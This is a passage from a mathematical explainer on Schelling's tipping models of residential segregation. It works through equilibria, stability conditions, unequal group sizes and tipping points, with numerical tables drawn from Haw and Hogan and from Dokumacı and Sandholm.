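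Crossing a curve does not necessarily tip the place, because the borders between outcomes pass through the unstable mixed equilibria and can lie well away from the curves. Haw and Hogan (2017), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganized segregation*, point out that Schelling tacitly treated the curves as these borders. In the last row of the table, the As are over their limit and start to leave, but the Bs are much further over theirs. Unless the As move out much faster than the Bs, the Bs disappear first and the As who left come back. Seeing members of one group leave is therefore not enough to predict that their group will disappear.

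### How newcomers upset a contented mix

In the region under both curves, everybody inside is content, yet the mix still breaks down. To follow this step by step, we need to assume how fast people move. The textbook chapter *Residential Segregation* (2009) gives a simple rule in which the number inside moves a fixed fraction of the way, each period, towards the number who would like to be inside at the current ratio. The table starts with ten people from each group, and the gap closes by a quarter each period.

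| Round | As inside | Bs inside | As who would like to be inside | Bs who would like to be inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 66 | 14 |
| 2 | 31 | 14 | 78 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 10 | 88 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 8 | 93 | 0 |

At the start, the ratio is one to one, which half of each group accepts. That is 50 As but only 25 Bs, so the As come in faster. By the second round there are 2.3 As for every B, which is more than the most tolerant B accepts. From then on, every B wants to leave, and each departure makes the ratio worse for the Bs who remain.

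No A is ever discontented in this sequence. The As who enter are tolerant and like the mix they find, but their arrival ruins it for the Bs. Each newcomer considers the ratio they will live with and ignores how they slightly change it for everyone else. If the Bs had moved in much faster than the As, they could have reached 44 while there were still ten As inside, and then the As would have left.

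### 100 of each group, with tolerances up to 5

Schelling's other main example has two groups of equal size that are more tolerant. The median person accepts up to 2.5 members of the other group for each member of their own, and the most tolerant person accepts up to five. Both groups have the curve *T*(*x*) = *x*(100 − *x*)/20.

To find an even mix for any highest tolerance *a*, write the straight-line schedule as *t*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *x*/100). With equal numbers inside, the ratio is one to one, so the least tolerant person inside must have a tolerance of exactly 1. Setting *a*(1 − *x*/100) = 1 gives

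*x* = 100(1 − 1/*a*) of each group.

This is 50 of each when *a* is 2, about 67 when *a* is 3, 80 when *a* is 5, and 90 when *a* is 10. If *a* is 1 or less, no such mix exists. The formula counts the people who accept being exactly half of the place, so it gives both stable and unstable equilibria.

The curves can also cross at lopsided mixes. Let *u* and *v* be the fractions of the two groups that are inside at a crossing, so *v* = *au*(1 − *u*) and *u* = *av*(1 − *v*). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *v* − *u* = *a*(*u* − *v*)(1 − *u* − *v*). If *u* and *v* differ, dividing by *u* − *v* gives *u* + *v* = 1 + 1/*a*. Adding the first two equations and using this sum gives *uv* = (1 + *a*)/*a*². When *a* is 5, the fractions add up to 1.2 and multiply to 0.24, so they are about 0.254 and 0.946. The lopsided mixes are about 25.4 As with 94.6 Bs, and the reverse.

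Two different numbers with that sum and that product exist only if *a* is more than 3. At exactly 3, the lopsided mixes merge with the even one, at 67 of each. Between 1 and 3 there is only the even mix. Three is also the level that Schelling gives as the minimum for a stable mix with equal groups and straight-line schedules, and Haw and Hogan derived the same limit. (The formal test of stability compares the slopes of the two curves where they cross.)

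When the mix is close to 80 As and 80 Bs, people move in and out until it returns to 80 and 80. If the number of As drops to 70, those 70 accept up to 105 Bs, so As outside come back in. A few more Bs also enter, because up to 83 Bs are content with 70 As, but the extra Bs leave as the As return. If the number of As rises to 90, they accept only 45 Bs, so the least tolerant As leave. Some Bs also leave, but they return once there are fewer As.

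The mix of 94.6 As and 25.4 Bs is unstable. With three more Bs, the Bs accept 102 As, so more Bs enter and As leave until there are 80 of each. With three fewer, they accept only 87 As, so Bs leave until the place is all A, which is also a stable equilibrium. Each lopsided mix is therefore a tipping point, in the sense of an unstable equilibrium that separates two basins of attraction. This explains Schelling's remark that an all-A place would need more than 25% of the Bs to enter together before it moved towards the even mix.

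Another way to find the equilibria, without drawing curves, is to choose a mix, count the people in each group who would accept it, and work out the mix those people would make up. If the two mixes are the same, the chosen mix is an equilibrium. The table shows this calculation for both of Schelling's examples.

| As' share of the place | Tolerances up to 2, 100 As and 50 Bs: willing As and Bs | Share of As among them | Tolerances up to 5, 100 of each: willing As and Bs | Share of As among them |
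|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 and 44 | 0% | 20 and 95 | 17% |
| 30% | 0 and 39 | 0% | 53 and 91 | 37% |
| 39% | 22 and 34 | 39% | 69 and 87 | 44% |
| 50% | 50 and 25 | 67% | 80 and 80 | 50% |
| 60% | 67 and 12.5 | 84% | 87 and 70 | 55% |
| 70% | 79 and 0 | 100% | 91 and 53 | 63% |
| 80% | 87.5 and 0 | 100% | 95 and 20 | 83% |

When tolerances go up to 2, the people who come in would raise any share above 39% and lower any share below it. When tolerances go up to 5, the people who come in at shares between about 21% and 79% would bring the place closer to half and half. This method works with any schedule, including one from a survey that no formula fits.

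### Unequal groups

The mix of 80 and 80 depends on the two groups being nearly equal in size. Suppose that there are still 100 As, that tolerances in both groups still run evenly from 0 to 5, and that the number of Bs falls:

| Bs in the population | Stable mix (As, Bs) | As' share of the place | As' share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80, 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 84, 68 | 55% | 53% |
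| 80 | 88, 54 | 62% | 56% |
| 74 | 91, 42 | 68% | 57% |
| 73 | none | – | 58% |

Removing ten Bs from the population takes 12 out of the place, and removing the next ten takes out another 14. Fewer Bs make the place more attractive to As, and the additional As drive out some of the remaining Bs. By Haw and Hogan's formula, the stable mix disappears when As outnumber Bs in the population by about 1.36 to 1. This is a tipping point, meaning the last population ratio at which a stable mixed equilibrium exists. A slightly higher ratio turns a place that is about a third B into one with no Bs.

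With 100 As and 50 Bs, Schelling's own case, no mix is stable. Even if all 50 Bs are inside, As keep coming until there are about 89. But Bs will accept at most 62.5 As, however many Bs are inside. With 89 As inside, only 32 Bs are willing to stay. As the others leave, the ratio worsens, and the number willing to stay falls to 22, then 11, then zero. The only mixed equilibrium is unstable, and *Residential Segregation* puts it at 10.7 As and 47.8 Bs. The chapter attributes the loss of the stable mix to "too many" tolerant people in the larger group.

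A stable mix is still possible with unequal groups if the smaller one is much more tolerant. Haw and Hogan give an example with 100 As, whose tolerances go up to 2, and 50 Bs, whose tolerances go up to 8. The stable mix is 75 As and 37.5 Bs, the same two-to-one ratio as in the population. In Detroit too, the smaller group was the more tolerant one. But if the As' tolerances go up only to 1, the stable mix disappears because too many Bs enter. The As never accept more than 25 Bs, and with 50 As inside, Bs would keep entering until there were 43 of them.

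Haw and Hogan show that, for straight-line schedules, a stable mix requires the larger group's highest tolerance, multiplied by the ratio of the larger group to the smaller, to exceed 3. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a stable mix. In the case with 100 As, 50 Bs and tolerances up to 5, the product is 10 and there is still no stable mix.

### When less tolerance helps

Schelling found that whether greater tolerance makes a lasting mix more likely depends on who becomes more tolerant. With 100 people in each group and tolerances up to 2, the only mixed equilibrium is the unstable 50 and 50. If the least tolerant 60 in each group become unwilling to live with the other group at all, average tolerance falls from 1 to 0.64, but a stable mix appears with 40 of each group inside. Those 40 would accept 48 members of the other group, so they have no reason to leave, and nobody outside wants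 to come in.

The same change makes a stable mix possible with 100 As and 50 Bs when tolerances run up to 5. If half of the As refuse to live with any Bs, the place settles at 50 As and 36 Bs. A rule keeping those As out would have the same effect. Dokumacı and Sandholm also give a case where a stable mix appears only after a large part of the majority becomes nearly intolerant.

Haw and Hogan show the opposite change, in which added tolerance destroys a mix. Both groups have 100 members and a highest tolerance of 10, but the schedules are curved, so tolerance drops quickly from one person to the next. There is a stable mix of about 54 and 54, even though the median person accepts a ratio of only about 1.2, less than the 1.5 that a stable mix would need with a straight-line schedule. If the Bs then get a straight-line schedule, their median tolerance rises to 5. Bs who used to stay out now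 enter, and with 54 As inside they would keep entering until there were 94 Bs. The As leave, because 54 As accept only 54 Bs.

Whether a place stays mixed thus depends more on the tolerance of people close to the margin than on the median tolerance, because their choices determine whether a few more arrivals or departures lead to others. Surveys that cover only four or five mixes may not measure that part of the tolerance schedule precisely.

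### One, three or more stable outcomes

With straight-line schedules, the place has either two or three stable equilibria, and when it has two, both are segregated. Schelling requires only that tolerance fall as one goes down the list. He found schedules meeting this requirement that give one, two, three, four or more stable equilibria, any of which can be mixed.

One of his examples divides each group into three blocks. Some people accept any ratio, some share the same limited tolerance, and the rest accept nobody from the other group. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 30 of the 100 As accept any ratio, 40 accept up to 0.6 Bs per A, and 30 accept no Bs, and the 100 Bs are divided the same way. The 30 fully tolerant people in each group are always inside. If no one else is inside, the ratio is one to one, which is too high for the middle block of either group, so 30 As and 30 Bs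 is stable. If the middle block of As is also inside, there are 70 As and 30 Bs. That is 0.43 Bs per A, which is within the middle block's limit, while the Bs outside would face more than two As each, so they stay out. The third stable outcome is the reverse, with 30 As and 70 Bs.

If the number of Bs in every block is halved, the 30 fully tolerant As face only 15 Bs, or 0.5 Bs per A, so the middle block of As enters. Even 30 As are too many for the middle block of Bs, because with all 20 of them inside there would be 0.86 As per B. The place therefore ends up with 70 As and 15 Bs, whatever mix it starts with.

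Another pair of Schelling's schedules shows that the general level of tolerance matters little. Suppose that all 100 people in each group have a tolerance of 1.1. If everybody is inside, the ratio is one to one and the mix is stable against small disturbances. If nine As leave, the other 91 face 1.099 Bs each, so they stay and the nine return. If ten leave, the remaining 90 face 1.11 each and all leave. Now give the *x*th most tolerant person in each group a tolerance of 90/*x*. In each group 81 people are more tolerant than before, but any number of As will now accept at most 90 Bs, and vice versa. Once more than 90 members of one group are inside, everybody in the other wants to leave, so no stable mix remains.

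Such cases require specially chosen schedules. Haw and Hogan tried two families of smoothly curved schedules and never found more than three mixed equilibria, the same maximum as with straight lines. Schelling notes that when there are several stable mixes, small changes in the schedules usually remove some of them. Segregated equilibria are much less sensitive to such changes. A forecaster with only rough schedules can therefore be more confident that an all-A or all-B place would stay that way than that a particular mix would last.

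### The empty place

If nobody is inside, the ratio of Bs to As is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An empty place isn't really an equilibrium, because everybody prefers this place to their alternative and the first person to enter would find nobody from the other group. The equations treat it as one because *T*(0) is 0 for both groups. Very small numbers cause a related problem, because one arrival can change the ratio a lot. With one A and one B inside, a second B doubles it.

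*Residential Segregation* ignores the difficulty on the grounds that the empty state is unstable and of little practical interest. Dokumacı and Sandholm avoid it by adding to each group a small number of people who will live in the place whatever the mix, so that neither group's number there is ever zero. In their version of Schelling's examples, they add only 0.01 people per group, and the equilibria hardly change. For example, the all-A outcome becomes 100.005 As and 0.01 Bs.

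Larger numbers of such committed residents can change the outcome. Dokumacı and Sandholm also modelled people who leave when a place has too few or too many members of the other group. In one case, with 100 As and 50 Bs who are fairly tolerant, there are three stable outcomes when each group has two committed residents, one mixed and two dominated by a single group. With six in each group, only the mixed outcome remains. Places dominated by one group have few residents in this version, because the most tolerant members of that group find them too uniform and move out. Six committed Bs among so few As are enough to make the place acceptable to the most tolerant of the other Bs, who then begin to move in.

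## Testing whether a mixed equilibrium is stable

So far, we have tested whether a mix is stable by adding or removing a few people and following what happens. A calculation can replace this, but it needs a definite rule for how people move. Schelling's rule includes an assumption about who is inside while the numbers are changing.

### Who is inside

Schelling's curves apply only if the people inside are always the most tolerant of their group. *T*(40) is the number of Bs that the 40 most tolerant As accept, and a different 40 As might accept far fewer.

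Dokumacı and Sandholm point out that the assumption has to be true at an equilibrium but can easily be false on the way there. Take 100 As and 100 Bs whose tolerances run evenly from 0 to 5, with 40 of each group inside. The ratio is one to one, which 80 of the As accept. If the 40 As inside are the most tolerant, they are all content, another 40 want to enter, and the number of As rises. But suppose ten of the 40 inside won't accept the ratio, perhaps because they moved in when there were fewer Bs. Then ten As want to leave and 50 want to enter. If the ten leave before the 50 arrive, the number of As falls, although it should rise under Schelling's rule.

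Dokumacı and Sandholm replace his rule with a *best-response dynamic*, in which people keep switching to whatever is currently best for them. In each short period, the same small fraction of people at every level of tolerance reconsider where to live. Suppose that a tenth reconsider each month. If the 40 most tolerant As are inside, four of the 40 willing outsiders enter and nobody leaves. If ten of the 40 As inside are discontented, five of the 50 willing outsiders enter and one of the ten leaves. The number of As inside rises by four in both cases.

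This is no coincidence. As in the textbook rule from the previous section, the monthly change is a fixed fraction of the gap between the number willing to be inside and the number who are, here a tenth of 80 − 40, whoever the insiders happen to be. If *x* is the number of As inside and *y* the number of Bs, then, with time measured in suitable units,

rate of change of *x* = (As who accept *y*/*x* Bs per A) − *x*

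rate of change of *y* = (Bs who accept *x*/*y* As per B) − *y*

Every path under this rule ends at an equilibrium, though not always the one nearest to where it began. The rule assumes that people all reconsider at the same rate, which is a simplification, since tenants can usually move faster than owners.

### Changing the ratio by one per cent

Only a change in the ratio of As to Bs can start people moving away from a mixed equilibrium, even an unstable one. If 80 As and 80 Bs drop to 72 of each, the ratio is still one to one, so 80 of each group are still willing to live there and the missing people come back.

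Let *r* = *y*/*x* be the number of Bs per A and *r*′ = *x*/*y* the number of As per B. People whose tolerance is very close to the ratio they face are nearly indifferent, so a small change in the mix would make them switch. Let *f*<sub>A</sub> be the density of As near *r*, measured as the number of As per unit of tolerance, and *f*<sub>B</sub> the density of Bs near *r*′. If the tolerances of 100 people run evenly from 0 to 5, the density is 20 throughout that range. The test has four steps.

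1. Raise the number of Bs per A by 1%. The As with tolerances between *r* and 1.01*r* are no longer willing to be inside, and there are 0.01 × *f*<sub>A</sub> × *r* of them.
2. There are *x* As at the equilibrium, so the number of willing As falls by *f*<sub>A</sub>*r*/*x* per cent. Call this percentage the As' sensitivity.
3. The number of As per B has fallen by 1%, which makes more Bs willing. Their number rises by *f*<sub>B</sub>*r*′/*y* per cent, which is the Bs' sensitivity.
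4. Among the people who are now willing to be inside, the number of Bs per A is therefore higher than before by the sum of the two sensitivities, in per cent.

If the sum is less than 1, the mix of willing people has moved less than the mix inside. As people move, the place returns to its old ratio. If the sum is more than 1, the mix of willing people has moved further, and the place follows it away from the equilibrium. Multiplying the sum by *x* gives the condition for stability in Dokumacı and Sandholm's form:

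*f*<sub>A</sub>·*r* + *f*<sub>B</sub>·*r*′² < *x*

The stability condition comes from the eigenvalues of the system, which are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. When both groups reconsider at the same speed, one eigenvalue is always −1 and describes changes that leave the ratio the same. The other is the sum of the sensitivities minus 1, so the equilibrium is stable when the sensitivities add up to less than 1. If one group reconsiders faster than the other, the eigenvalues change but this condition does not.

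### Why few nearly indifferent people make a mix stable

Suppose nobody in a mixed place is close to their limit, and a few As leave for reasons unrelated to the mix. The ratio gets slightly worse for the remaining As, but they are all still willing to stay. Just as many As want to live there as before, so others replace the ones who left. If many As are close to their limits, the first few departures make others unwilling to stay, and when those As leave, still more become unwilling.

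The Bs matter too, because the place becomes more attractive to them when As leave. If few Bs are nearly indifferent, few come in, and the As return before the mix has changed much. If many Bs are nearly indifferent, they can arrive faster than the As return, and then more As begin to leave. A group with a sensitivity above 1 makes the mix unstable by itself, however low the other group's sensitivity is.

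The previous section's examples are easy to check. With 100 people in each group and tolerances running evenly from 0 to *a*, the density is 100/*a* in both groups. The even mix has 100(1 − 1/*a*) of each, and both ratios are 1, so the condition is

200/*a* < 100 − 100/*a*

| Highest tolerance *a* | Left side | Right side (As inside) | Sum of sensitivities | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 2 | unstable |
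| 2.5 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | unstable |
| 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1 | borderline |
| 3.5 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 0.8 | stable |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | stable |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 0.22 | stable |

Adding 100/*a* to both sides gives 300/*a* < 100, so the even mix is stable when *a* is more than 3, the figure that Schelling gave without a derivation. Larger disturbances have a similar effect. Suppose that there are 1.1 Bs per A instead of one. If *a* = 5, then 78 As and 82 Bs are willing to be inside, or 1.05 Bs per A, so the disturbance roughly halves. If *a* = 2, then 45 As and 54.5 Bs are willing, or 1.21 Bs per A, so it roughly doubles.

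The mix of 94.6 As and 25.4 Bs at *a* = 5 fails the test by a wide margin, with 284 on the left side and 95 on the right. Nearly all of the 284 comes from the Bs, whose sensitivity is 2.94, compared with 0.06 for the As. When one B leaves, the number of As per B rises from 3.73 to 3.88, but the number of Bs per A falls only from 0.27 to 0.26. Dokumacı and Sandholm conclude that when one group is heavily outnumbered, stability depends mainly on how many of its members are nearly indifferent.

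The test also explains why a stable mix can appear when a group becomes less tolerant. In an example from Dokumacı and Sandholm, there are 50 Bs with tolerances spread evenly from 0 to 5. If all 100 As have tolerances between 3 and 5, the only mixed equilibrium has about 10 As and 48 Bs and is unstable. If 60 of the As have tolerances below 0.5 instead, a mix of 40 As and 40 Bs appears, with about one B per A. (The text gives 40 rather than 60, but the equilibria it reports fit 60.) No A has a tolerance between 0.5 and 3, so no A is nearly indifferent and the As' sensitivity is zero. The left side of the test is 10 and the right side is 40, so the mix is stable.

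The segregated equilibria pass the stability test most easily. In an all-A place, a B would face a ratio that no B accepts, so no B is close to indifferent about entering. One or two Bs would matter only to the few As with almost no tolerance.

### What the test can miss

The test covers only small disturbances, so a mix with a low sum may still collapse after a large one. In the earlier case where all 200 people have a tolerance of 1.1, nobody is nearly indifferent at one to one, so the sum is zero, the best possible result, but the mix collapses if ten As leave. At *a* = 5 the sum is higher, at 0.5, but the mix survives until one group makes up about 79% of the place. The distance to the nearest unstable mix has to be checked separately.

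If the sum is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. The two curves may even coincide for a stretch. Dokumacı and Sandholm construct schedules on which, ignoring a few committed residents, every mix of 100 people with a ratio of Bs to As between 3/4 and 4/3 is an equilibrium. If a place with these schedules drifts from 50:50 to 45:55, it stays there. These equilibria are neutral, like those in the club where everybody accepted their group being a quarter of the members.

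Surveys can also be used to estimate the sensitivities. In the Detroit survey of 1976, 59% of white respondents would have stayed in a neighbourhood with one Black household for every two white ones, and 36% would have stayed with eight Black households to seven white ones. The ratio of Black to white households more than doubles between those two cards, and the share willing to stay falls by about two fifths, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.6. Their answers about moving in give about 0.75 between the cards with three and eight Black households. Almost all Black respondents accepted the mixed neighbourhoods they were shown, so their sensitivity would have added little.

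On those figures, a mixed equilibrium in that range would have been stable. But the cards are so far apart that they give only the average sensitivity across the range. If many white residents had limits close to one Black household per white one, the sensitivity there could have been well above 1 without showing up in the answers.

### Reading stability off the two curves

An analyst who has already drawn the curves can use their slopes instead. Dokumacı and Sandholm prove that, with As on the horizontal axis and Bs on the vertical axis, a mixed equilibrium is stable if both curves slope downwards where they cross and the As' curve is steeper. Otherwise it is unstable, except in borderline cases where the curves just touch.

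For two equal groups with straight-line schedules, the As' curve has a slope of 2 − *a* at the even mix, and the Bs' curve has a slope of 1/(2 − *a*). At *a* = 5 the slopes are −3 and −1/3, so the As' curve is steeper and the mix is stable. At *a* = 3 both slopes are −1. At *a* = 2.5 they are −1/2 and −2, so the As' curve is flatter and the mix is unstable. At *a* = 2 the As' curve is flat and the Bs' curve is vertical, so the mix is also unstable.

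The slopes determine whether a small disturbance shrinks or grows as the two groups respond in turn. Suppose three extra As move in at the mix of 80 and 80. About 79 Bs will live with 83 As, one fewer than before. With one B fewer, there is room for only a third of an extra A, so most of the three leave again. At *a* = 2.5, the even mix is 60 and 60. One extra A drives out about two Bs, whose absence attracts about four more As, so the disturbance quadruples in one round.

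The slope rule and the density condition agree because the slope of the As' curve equals *r* − *x*/*f*<sub>A</sub>. When few As are nearly indifferent, *f*<sub>A</sub> is small and the curve falls steeply, since the next A in line is much less tolerant than the last one inside. The slope rule also doesn't depend on the best-response dynamic. It follows from Haw and Hogan's equations too, in which the number of As changes at the rate *x* × (*T*(*x*) − *y*).

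### Which straight-line schedules allow a stable mix

Haw and Hogan also worked out exactly when a stable mix exists if both schedules are straight lines down to zero. Let *a* be the highest tolerance among the As, *b* the highest among the Bs, and *k* the number of As for each B in the population, with the As at least as numerous. Besides the condition that *ak* exceed 3, there are limits on *b*:

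*b*± = [9*ak* − 2(*ak*)² ± 2√(*ak*(*ak* − 3)³)] / [*a*(4 − *ak*)]

When *ak* is between 3 and 4, a stable mix exists if *b* is between *b*₋ and *b*₊. When *ak* is more than 4, *b* only has to be above *b*₋. (At exactly 4, the formula would divide by zero, so the lower limit is 13.5/*a* instead.) *Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* (2024) corrects a slip in how Haw and Hogan rescaled their equations, but confirms this formula.

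For example, suppose there are twice as many As as Bs and the most tolerant A accepts 1.75 Bs per A. Then *ak* is 3.5, the numerator is 7 ± 1.32, the denominator is 0.875, and *b* has to be between 6.5 and 9.5. The table gives the limits on *b* for other values of *a*.

| Highest tolerance among the As | Equal groups | Twice as many As as Bs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | no stable mix | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| 2 | no stable mix | above 6.75 |
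| 3 | no stable mix | above 7.2 |
| 3.5 | 3.2 to 4.8 | above 7.4 |
| 5 | above 3.5 | above 7.6 |
| 10 | above 3.8 | above 7.8 |

The upper limit exists because very tolerant Bs can overwhelm the As, who never accept more than 25*a* of them. Once *a* reaches 2, the As can accept all 50 Bs and the upper limit disappears.

*b* has a lower limit because the As can crowd out the Bs, and the limit rises as the As become more tolerant. It never exceeds 4 when the groups are equal, or 8 when the As outnumber the Bs two to one, because at those values the Bs can accept all 100 As. When *b* is lower, more tolerance among the As can destroy a stable mix. For equal groups with *b* = 3.4, a stable mix exists when the As' highest tolerance is 4 but not when it is 5.

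These limits depend on the schedules being straight lines. For any other shape, the analyst has to find the crossings and apply the density condition or the slope rule to each one.

### Two things called a tipping point

Schelling applied his curves to neighbourhoods with a fixed number of houses and found several points where something changed abruptly or a cumulative process began. He thought it was rarely clear which of these to call the tipping point, and none had to lie at the typical person's tolerance. The stability test helps to separate the two meanings of "tipping point" now in common use.

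Haw and Hogan define tipping as a disturbance that moves a place from one basin into another, which fits the use of "tipping point" for an unstable equilibrium between two basins. For equal groups and *a* = 5, the tipping points lie at 21% and 79% A. Under the best-response dynamic they are exact boundaries between basins, because whether the ratio rises or falls depends only on its current value.

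A place reaches its last stable mix through a gradual change in tolerance, group size or some other factor. The table shows both kinds of tipping point as the highest tolerance in both groups falls from 5 to 3. All figures are the As' share of the place.

| Highest tolerance in both groups | 100 As, 100 Bs: stable mix | Unstable mixes | 100 As, 95 Bs: stable mix | Unstable mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
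| 5 | 50% | 21%, 79% | 53% | 21%, 78% |
| 4 | 50% | 28%, 72% | 54% | 27%, 71% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 33%, 67% | 58% | 32%, 63% |
| 3.2 | 50% | 39%, 61% | none | 36% |
| 3 | none | 50% | none | 39% |

When the groups are exactly equal, the two unstable mixes approach 50% from opposite sides as *a* falls, and both reach it at *a* = 3. A 50:50 equilibrium remains but is unstable. *Dynamical systems of self-organized segregation* identifies this special case as a *dual cusp*.

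With only five fewer Bs, the stable mix meets just one of the unstable mixes, at about 60% A, and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a *fold*. It happens when *a* falls to about 3.46, so a 5% difference in group size raises the tolerance needed for a stable mix by about 15%. Real groups are rarely exactly equal in size, so the fold is the case to expect. Below 3.46, a place that had settled at 60% A has no stable mix left and becomes all A.

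A change in the number of Bs can have the same effect. In another of Dokumacı and Sandholm's examples, the 100 As have tolerances running evenly from 0 to 2 Bs per A, and every B has a tolerance of at least three As per B. In an equilibrium mix that includes all *y* Bs, the number of As, *x*, satisfies *x*² − 100*x* + 50*y* = 0. With 45 Bs, the solutions are about 66 As, which is stable, and about 34, which is unstable. With 50 Bs, the only solution is 50 As. With more than 50 Bs, such as 55, there is no solution, so no mix that includes all of them can last.

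The two senses can give very different tipping points for the same place. With 100 As, 95 Bs and a highest tolerance *a* of 5, the unstable mix on the As' side is at 78% As, while the fold, where the stable mix disappears, is at 60%. The two senses also call for different precautions. If the danger is crossing an unstable mix, the size of a sudden shock matters, such as a large employer closing. If the danger is a fold, conditions can deteriorate slowly while the mix hardly moves. As *a* falls from 5 to 3.5, the As' share rises only from 53% to 58%, but the unstable mix moves from 78% to 63%, so a much smaller shock could tip the place.

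Slower recovery from small disturbances may warn that a mix is close to becoming unstable, and somebody who follows only the average mix would miss it. As *a* falls from 5 to 3.5, the sum of the sensitivities rises from 0.51 to 0.90, and a disturbance to the ratio fades at a rate proportional to 1 minus that sum. If a tenth of people reconsider each month, half of a small disturbance disappears in about 14 months when *a* is 5, and in nearly six years when it is 3.5.

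Undoing the change that caused a fold doesn't reverse the tipping. If tolerance falls to 3.2, the place becomes all A. If tolerance then recovers to 5, the stable mix of 53% exists again, but the place stays all A because that state is stable at every tolerance in the table.

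## When both groups divide themselves between two options

In the one-place models, anyone who left could live among their own group somewhere else. Students who must attend one of two colleges, or workers who choose between two kinds of job, have no such alternative. Anyone who leaves one option joins the other and changes the mix in both.

Let *x* be the fraction of As in option 1, and *y* the fraction of Bs in option 1. Let *q* be the As' share of the population, and *T* the fraction of all people in option 1. Both groups are so large that one person's move hardly changes the mix in either option.

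### If only own-group share matters

The As make up *qx*/*T* of option 1 and *q*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *T*) of option 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount by which their share is higher in option 1:

*D* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) / [*T*(1 − *T*)]

For the Bs the difference is −*D*, because the two groups' shares add up to one in each option.

If *x* = *y*, then *D* is zero. Both options have the same mix as the population, so nobody can raise their own-group share by switching. Every such state is an equilibrium, except the two in which everybody is in one option, because anyone who moved to the empty option would raise their own-group share to 100%.

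None of these equilibria is stable. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 30 As and 30 Bs are in option 1. If one more A moves to option 1, As make up 50.8% of it and 49.6% of option 2. Every A in option 2 and every B in option 1 would then gain by switching. Each switch widens the gap between *x* and *y*, so the groups separate completely. *D* has the same sign as *x* − *y* whatever the group sizes, so a population that is 90% A would separate just as easily.

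### Adding tastes

People also choose a college for its courses or its location. Each person has a taste difference *t*, which is positive if they prefer option 1 and negative if they prefer option 2. Each A gains *J*<sub>A</sub> points per unit of own-group share, and each B gains *J*<sub>B</sub>. An A chooses option 1 if *t* + *J*<sub>A</sub>*D* is positive, and a B chooses it if *t* − *J*<sub>B</sub>*D* is positive.

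Suppose half of each group prefers each option. Then *x* = *y* = ½ is an equilibrium, the proportional outcome with the two options equally full. Let *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> be the densities of tastes at zero, meaning the fraction of each group per point of taste around indifference between the options. We can test whether the equilibrium is stable by introducing a small gap *g* = *x* − *y* and seeing how people respond.

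1. With *T* = ½, the formula gives *D* = 4*q*(1 − *q*)*g*.
2. Option 1 has become *J*<sub>A</sub>*D* points better for the As. Those who liked option 2 better by less than that now choose option 1, and they are a fraction *f*<sub>A</sub>*J*<sub>A</sub>*D* of the group.
3. Option 1 has become *J*<sub>B</sub>*D* points worse for the Bs, so a fraction *f*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub>*D* of them now choose option 2.
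4. The gap between the fractions that want option 1 is therefore (*f*<sub>A</sub>*J*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub>)*D*.

Substituting for *D*, the new gap is *g* multiplied by

*k* = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*f*<sub>A</sub>*J*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub>)

If *k* is more than 1, the gap grows and the proportional outcome is unstable, but if *k* is less than 1, the gap closes. The same logic applies to the one-place condition on the two groups' sensitivities.

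The size of *k* also determines how fast a gap grows. If a tenth of people reconsider each month and *k* is 1.2, a small gap grows by 2% a month. At that rate, a gap of one percentage point would take about 16 years to reach 50 points, so an unstable mix can look steady for a long time.

If one option is more popular than the other, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/[*T*(1 − *T*)], which is larger because a few arrivals change the mix of a small place more. For an option that attracts only a fifth of each group (*T* = 0.2), it is 6.25.

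### Tastes spread evenly

Suppose tastes in both groups are spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the density is ½ everywhere, and both groups have the same *J*. For groups of equal size, *k* then equals *J*, and the 50:50 mix is unstable if *J* exceeds 1. Because the density is the same throughout, any gap then keeps growing until the groups separate completely. If *J* is below 1, every gap closes.

The result changes if the groups have slightly different tastes. Suppose that 55% of the As and 45% of the Bs prefer option 1. This 10-point gap makes option 1 more attractive to the As and less attractive to the Bs, so the gap widens. For *J* below 1, it settles at 10/(1 − *J*) points. That gives a split of 60:40 if *J* is 0.5, 75:25 if *J* is 0.8, and complete separation if *J* is 0.9. A 75:25 split can therefore come from either a stable system that has magnified a small difference in tastes or an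 unstable one that started with no difference.

### Logistic tastes

Real tastes probably cluster around a typical value, with a few people who strongly prefer one option. The *logistic* distribution has this shape. Its scale parameter β is larger when tastes lie closer to zero. If an option's mix gives it an advantage of *z* points, the fraction of people who choose it is 1/(1 + exp(−β*z*)). This is the usual model for choice experiments, where β*J* is the estimated weight on own-group share.

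The density at zero is β/4, so for equal groups *k* is β*J*/2, and the even mix is unstable if β*J* exceeds 2. Separation is never complete, because some people like an option enough to put up with being outnumbered there. For equal groups, *y* ends up at 1 − *x*, *D* becomes 2*x* − 1, and the final split solves

*x* = 1/(1 + exp(−β*J*(2*x* − 1)))

| β*J* | 2 or less | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
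| Final split of each group | 50:50 | 69:31 | 75:25 | 86:14 | 93:7 | 98:2 |

Just above the threshold, the split is very sensitive to β*J*. A forecaster who estimates β*J* at 2.1, with a margin of error of 0.3, can't rule out any split from 50:50 to about 85:15.

With logistic tastes, the proportional outcome is unstable if 2*q*(1 − *q*)β*J* exceeds 1, regardless of how popular each option is. When most people prefer the same option, each move changes the smaller option's mix more, but fewer people are nearly indifferent, and these two effects cancel exactly.

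### One large group and one small one

The factor 4*q*(1 − *q*) is 1 for equal groups, 0.96 for groups of 60 and 40, 0.64 for 80 and 20, and 0.36 for 90 and 10. When one group is small, moving a tenth of it changes the mix by only a percentage point or two, so the proportional outcome stays stable under stronger preferences. With tastes spread evenly, *J* has to exceed 1.56 to make it unstable when the groups are 80 and 20, and 2.78 when they are 90 and 10.

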